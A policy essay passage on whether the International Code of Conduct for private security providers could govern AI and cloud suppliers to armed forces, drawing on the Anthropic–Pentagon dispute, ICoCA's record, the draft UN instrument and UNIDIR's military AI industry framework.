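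The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon seems to have begun with the Pentagon's use of Claude inside Palantir's software, according to Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* (2026), so Anthropic was one step removed from the user. But ignorance of the end use was not the main problem, because the two sides were arguing openly about permitted uses and the Pentagon had stated its demand plainly.

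The appeals court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim that a supplier cannot stop an end use. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The judges thus treated the supplier's control over its product as a danger. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, expects contractual limits on surveillance to fail and thinks that only restrictions built into the model would reliably deter it. Those restrictions are close to what the Pentagon feared, so a company that adopted them could give the government a stronger reason to exclude it.

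Anthropic's refusal did not take Claude out of the war, at least at first. Palantir's chief executive confirmed that his company's systems were using Claude during the conflict with Iran, which began on 28 February. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and within days was explaining what safeguards its contract would contain. The consequences for Anthropic were much worse than any Microsoft is known to have faced. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar other contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

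Part of the difference is that Microsoft refused a foreign ministry, while Anthropic refused the United States, which in Montreux terms was both its contracting state and its home state. The government that would normally oversee Anthropic's exports was therefore also the customer it had refused. The Montreux Document does not protect a supplier in that position.

The dispute tests the Code less directly than it appears to, because paragraph 25 concerns unlawful uses, while Anthropic also wanted to rule out some uses that may be lawful. A company could accept an "any lawful use" clause and still keep its promise under the paragraph, at least on paper. This would become difficult if the company and its customer disagreed about what the law allows. If the company then withdrew a function, the Pentagon would see it much as it sees Anthropic, which it has just excluded.

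In both disputes, the customer could turn to another supplier. That weakens any company that refuses alone, which is a reason for common rules, provided competitors accept them too.

### Whether the label would invite attack

Companies might also fear that joining a code for military and security contractors would make them targets. The danger is real, since drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes this as the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. The drones were Iranian, according to *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog article by the legal researcher Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon. On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American technology companies, including Palantir,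 Microsoft and Google, as "legitimate targets" and told their employees to evacuate. The Guards justified the list by what they said the companies were doing to help track and kill people, not by membership of a code of conduct.

The label given to a company does not change how humanitarian law treats its staff or buildings. Under the Montreux Document, the status of a contractor's staff depends on humanitarian law, case by case, and in particular on the work they do. A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre that serves an army can meet this test whether or not its owner has signed a code of conduct. Signing one would not make a target of a data centre that serves only hospitals and banks. Public information does not establish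 whether the three Amazon sites were supporting military operations, so outsiders cannot confidently apply the test to them.

Analysts also disagree about how the test applies to cloud systems. These systems can move work to other sites almost at once, so Greipl and colleagues think an attacker may struggle to show a definite advantage from destroying one site. UNIDIR argues that the assessment must ignore this backup capacity. If UNIDIR is right, data centres have less protection than their owners may think.

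Most employees of technology companies keep their civilian protection from attack. In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Keskin Kalyon argues that Palantir's human resources staff and the engineers who build its general software are too remote from the fighting to count as direct participants. An engineer who helps run a targeting system in a live campaign may count, but only while doing that work. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, would give more weight to how critical a person's contribution is, which could expose more specialists to attack. Keskin Kalyon thinks attackers could too easily abuse such a test. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a protected civilian.

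A hostile government could still use the label "military contractor" as a pretext, or mistake it for proof. ICoCA could reduce that risk by describing technology members by the services they provide, since the Code does not require anyone to use that label for them.

Extending the rules could make staff and customers safer. Greipl and colleagues advise technology companies to train employees in humanitarian law and, where feasible, to keep the systems that armies use separate from those of civilian customers. Separation can be expensive or technically impossible, and some of it must be done before a war starts. Under the Code, security companies are already expected to make their staff individually identifiable at work, and a rule on separating military from civilian servers would be a reasonable digital equivalent.

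## Whether voluntary rules are strong enough, and what else is proposed

Even if the Code suited technology suppliers, it would be voluntary, and a company might sign it without changing its conduct. ICoCA's record with security companies is the best available evidence of how it would handle an AI or cloud company.

### ICoCA's record

In the year to October 2025, ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies, had seven "active compliance concerns" and terminated no memberships, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). Nine complaints is few for 177 companies working in 106 territories. This may be because the companies are behaving well, or because the people they harm have never heard of ICoCA. The count alone doesn't show which, and ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) has no section on complaints to compare it with.

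ICoCA also turned away nine other complaints because they were not about private security companies. It would probably turn away a complaint about a cloud provider today too, unless it acted on its own argument that some technology companies are security companies.

Participation fell far below the 708 early signatories but has been recovering. The Swiss government's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct* put the number of committed companies at about 100 in 2020. ICoCA had 157 in October 2024 and 189 by April 2026. In the year to October 2025, 34 companies joined but the total rose by only 20, so about 14 must have left. Nothing suggests that any of them left to avoid an investigation, but a company could presumably resign for that reason, and ICoCA could not stop it.

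ICoCA cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, so it relies heavily on companies' yearly self-assessments. ICoCA's *2021 Company Self-Assessment* (2022) says the secretariat uses the answers internally and in its work with the company concerned. An early version of ICoCA's *Articles of Association* (2013) described the complaints process as a way "to support Member companies" in meeting their commitments. This supportive approach is sensible for a guarding firm with poor paperwork but less suited to a company that denies wrongdoing. A military software supplier may also hold classified records that it cannot share.

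ICoCA's first field review, at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, shows what the association can do within these limits. In April 2024 UN human rights experts wrote about alleged abuses at the mine, which Barrick runs, and mentioned the ICoCA-certified company that guards it. ICoCA's team visited that December and spoke to guards, managers, police, civil society groups and local representatives. It found no credible evidence against the security company and sent a detailed report with recommendations to both the company and Barrick, which is an ICoCA observer.

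The team did not investigate the public security forces at the mine, because ICoCA's remit covered only private security. Investigators at a mine can at least try to separate what guards did from what police did. With a decision-support system, most of the harm would come through the actions of the customer's own officers. Investigators with the same remit could establish whether the supplier had tested its software and trained the users, but not whether the strikes were lawful.

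Another question is who would judge a military supplier. In 2025 the committee that advises ICoCA's board on compliance had two members from governments (the United Kingdom and the United States), two from security companies and two from civil society. If a complaint concerned software that the Pentagon uses, the American member would need to step aside. Governments had also left one of their four seats on the board unfilled in both October 2024 and October 2025.

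The Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance (DCAF), which supported the Code's creation, argues that a more comprehensive framework is needed because of "persistent gaps in human rights protection and accountability". ICoCA itself acknowledges that prosecutors have won very few cases over corporate complicity in abuses by security companies, and that most victims get no remedy.

ICoCA has responded by helping people use the courts. In August 2025 it launched the Corporate Accountability Initiative with the legal group TRIAL International and organisations in six countries, including Iraq, Colombia and Nigeria. The project, partly funded by the European Union, supports lawsuits and trains local groups to document abuses. Unlike ICoCA, courts can order a company to produce documents and pay compensation. The approach may be harder to use against software suppliers, because a family that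 loses its home in an airstrike will rarely know which company's software helped to choose the target.

### Using contracts to enforce the Code

Supporters of the Code have a good answer to the charge that it lacks force: customers can write it into their contracts. Buzatu calls this "a new take on binding international regulation of private actors". A breach of the Code then becomes a breach of contract, and the customer can end the deal or claim damages.

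Governments have used this method with guards. In 2013 the US State Department said it planned to require ICoCA membership from bidders for its next worldwide contract to protect diplomats. Switzerland has gone further. Since 2015, Swiss law has required security companies based there to sign up to the Code before they work abroad. The Pentagon, the largest buyer of military technology, requires its security contractors to meet a management standard but not to join ICoCA.

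The method works well with guarding companies because customers can replace them. At the end of October 2025 a buyer had 85 certified companies to choose from, and a firm that lost its certificate might lose much of its business. But only a few companies can supply a large military cloud or a leading AI model, and once a ministry has moved its files to one of them and trained its staff on the system, leaving is expensive. The supplier may also earn most of its money from civilian customers, so it could decline to bid. A government therefore has most leverage before it signs the first contract. It would have more if several governments used the same clause, because a supplier that might refuse Norway would be more reluctant to refuse all of ICoCA's member governments.

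Scarcity may not be the main obstacle, however. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was prepared to remove one of the leading AI models from its systems to get a contract with fewer restrictions on use. A government that cared as much about human rights safeguards could presumably press just as hard for them.

The strength of a contract clause depends on how much the customer wants to enforce it. That is tolerable when the danger is that a guard will shoot someone, because the customer usually wants to prevent that too, but it is a serious weakness when the customer's own forces may misuse the product. Home states could partly correct this by following Switzerland's example and legally requiring companies that supply foreign armed forces to become members, whatever the customer wants. This would not help where the home state is also the customer, as it was for Anthropic.

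### The Geneva Dialogue and other technology pledges

Switzerland also has an initiative for technology companies, the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace. The Swiss foreign ministry started it in 2018 and runs it with DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation. Researchers, technical specialists and civil society groups take part, as do companies, which have included Microsoft, Huawei and Kaspersky.

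UN member states have agreed on voluntary norms for how governments should behave in cyberspace. The Dialogue's main product, the Geneva Manual, sets out how everyone else should help put them into practice. Its first edition, from 2023, covers supply chain security and the reporting of software flaws. It recommends that manufacturers build security into their products from the start and have a process for receiving reports of flaws and fixing them.

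The Manual's advantage over the Code is that technology companies helped write it and it covers design. But it deals with whether a product is secure, not how customers use it. A targeting system could be well protected against hackers and still help an army attack civilians. The Manual also has no rules on selling to armed forces, so it could supplement an extended Code but not replace it.

An older pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018, restricts what companies may do for government customers, which few industry texts do. Its 34 original signatories, including Microsoft and Facebook, promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* reports that 45 companies had signed by that June, but that Apple, Amazon and Google had not. The pledge covers only cyberattacks and does not define who counts as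 innocent. Signatories also promised to report publicly on their progress, but the pledge has no equivalent of ICoCA's certification or complaints process.

### The UN framework for military AI companies

The Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain is the proposal that best matches the problem. UNIDIR is developing it with the UN human rights office. They launched it in February 2026 at an international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

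UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies. The project starts from companies' decisions about system design, data, testing and maintenance after delivery. Lubin thinks the Code neglects these decisions. The project also aims to show governments how to buy responsibly, so a ministry could eventually copy parts of the guidelines into its tenders. Because the framework is written for companies that make military AI, nobody would have to argue about whether they count as security companies.

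The framework's main weakness is that it remains unfinished. UNIDIR's launch announcement (2026) suggested that the guidelines were complete, but it also asked for collaborators to help develop the framework, and the project's page still describes what the framework "will be". In late October, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing for a shared framework in a UNIDIR article, *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*.

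The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation; others chose not to be listed publicly. UNIDIR says that contributing implies no endorsement and no binding commitment. This probably makes companies easier to recruit, but it also means that Microsoft's participation is little evidence of what it would accept. The project's description also has no mention of anyone who would check compliance or hear complaints. On those points the framework is weaker than the Code.

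Companies that help to write rules may shape them to suit themselves, a danger known as regulatory capture. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines this danger in international talks on military AI generally and suggests ways for states to reduce it. The UNIDIR project needs engineers' knowledge, so excluding companies would be a mistake. Letting them contribute anonymously is harder to justify, because readers of the finished guidelines will want to know whether a company that sells targeting software helped to draft the part that covers it.

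### A binding UN instrument

In 2017 the UN Working Group on mercenaries called for a legally binding instrument on private military and security companies, after its four-year study of the laws of 60 states found more gaps than good practices (Scoop, *Calls for new international standards on private military*, 2017). The same year, the UN Human Rights Council set up a separate group for governments to negotiate a text. ICoCA takes part in these talks and presents itself as supporting them (ICoCA, 2025), so it does not treat the Code and a UN instrument as rivals.

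The latest text is the revised fifth draft of 27 March 2026, which governments discussed at the negotiating group's seventh session that spring. Its definition of military and security services closely follows the Montreux Document's, but adds "intelligence and investigation" and extends logistical and operational support for armed forces to "cyberspace or outer space" (reproduced in Privacy International, 2026). The draft would almost certainly cover a company that runs an army's targeting software. It might also cover one that rents storage to an army, since storage is arguably a form of logistical support, and the case for covering it is stronger than under the Montreux Document or the Code.

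A binding text could also do things that ICoCA cannot. States that joined would have to pass laws that companies could not escape by resigning from an association, and their regulators could demand documents, refuse licences and punish companies that broke the rules.

How much the draft would demand is less clear. To qualify for a licence, companies would need policies that "promote" human rights due diligence, staff training and openness about contracts and ownership. A company could "promote" these things without doing much. The clause on openness requires disclosure only to the appropriate authorities and includes an exception for commercial confidentiality. The exception is in square brackets, which in UN drafts usually mark wording that is not yet agreed. Military AI suppliers would probably rely on the exception often.

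Privacy International wants seven changes. Several add privacy to existing clauses, so that due diligence would include an assessment of how a company handles personal data, and staff would have to learn the lawful use of surveillance technology. It would also strengthen the verb on training from "promote" to "conduct". The most important change is a new Article 11bis, modelled on the draft's rules for weapons. Under it, states would have to:

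- control how security companies acquire and use surveillance technology, including AI-based tools;
- ban the transfer of such technology to these companies, and its use by them, if its design or foreseeable use is incompatible with human rights law;
- ban these companies from unlawfully processing, passing on or selling personal data.

The reference to design would go further than anything in the Code. But the article regulates what security companies buy and use, not what armies buy and use. Privacy International mentions Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine's defence ministry early in the war. If Clearview searched for faces on the ministry's behalf, it would be providing intelligence, so the new article would apply to it. If it only sold the ministry a licence and Ukrainian officers did the searching, Clearview could argue that it had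 supplied a product, not a security service. The amendments would need a rule on transfers to armed forces to cover that case.

Other critics find the draft too weak for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosidze (2025) examined an earlier version for the Geneva Academy in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*. The Academy's summary of the paper reports "critical shortcomings" in how that version deals with the spread of weapons. An article in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on PMSCs* (2025) describes the draft as a positive first step that fails to deal adequately with the threat from privatisation itself.

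The larger problem is getting states to agree. The negotiators first met in May 2019, and after seven sessions they had still not settled whether the result should be binding. Their mandate is to write a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof". According to Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025), the Council last extended the talks only to October 2026, so they needed another renewal to continue. Even a finished treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, so the United States, home to most of the largest cloud and AI companies, would have no new duties if it stayed out. Other countries could still impose conditions when they bought from those companies, as they already can without a treaty.

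### Keeping the work inside the state

Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, made a more drastic proposal to the UN Working Group on mercenaries, which was preparing a report on technology. Its summary of the advice, *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026), published on 8 April 2026, originally called for states to stop relying on the private sector for digital operations. It argued that privatised security, without proper accountability, had given commercial spyware room to spread. In a later version of the summary, Citizen Lab omits that call and describes reliance on private companies as raising legal and policy issues that remain "significant obstacles" to respect for human rights.

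In September 2026, when the Working Group's report was due at the Human Rights Council, UN experts warned that mercenaries and private military and security groups were increasingly using AI, drones and new surveillance tools, and that this threatened human rights (ABC Color, *Expertos alertan sobre el creciente uso de tecnologías como la IA*, 2026). The warning is about armed and security groups that use technology, so it does not by itself show that a company selling software to a regular army needs the same rules.

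The best argument for Citizen Lab's original position is that it makes responsibility clear. When a state's own staff carry out an operation, the state is responsible for it under international law, and nobody has to work out whether a contractor was acting on its instructions. Using state staff also removes the profit motive and the risk that a company will later sell the same intrusive tool to a worse government.

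But few states could build AI models or data centres to the standard that companies now offer, and a state that tried might end up with less reliable systems, which could put more civilians at risk. Public ownership also does not guarantee lawful conduct. In the case that led Microsoft to suspend some of its services, a military unit was reportedly conducting the mass surveillance, and Microsoft supplied the storage. If the unit had owned the servers, no outside supplier could have cut it off.

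In 2010 the Working Group on mercenaries proposed a treaty that would have barred states from outsourcing certain "inherently State functions", including intelligence and direct participation in hostilities. The current UN draft lists intelligence among the services it covers, which suggests that many governments now expect companies to provide it. It would be more practical for states to reserve only particular tasks, such as approving targets or running offensive cyber operations, and buy the rest. The Montreux Document already recommends that states decide which services companies may provide, so a government could adopt this rule for software without waiting for a new treaty or for ICoCA to amend the Code.
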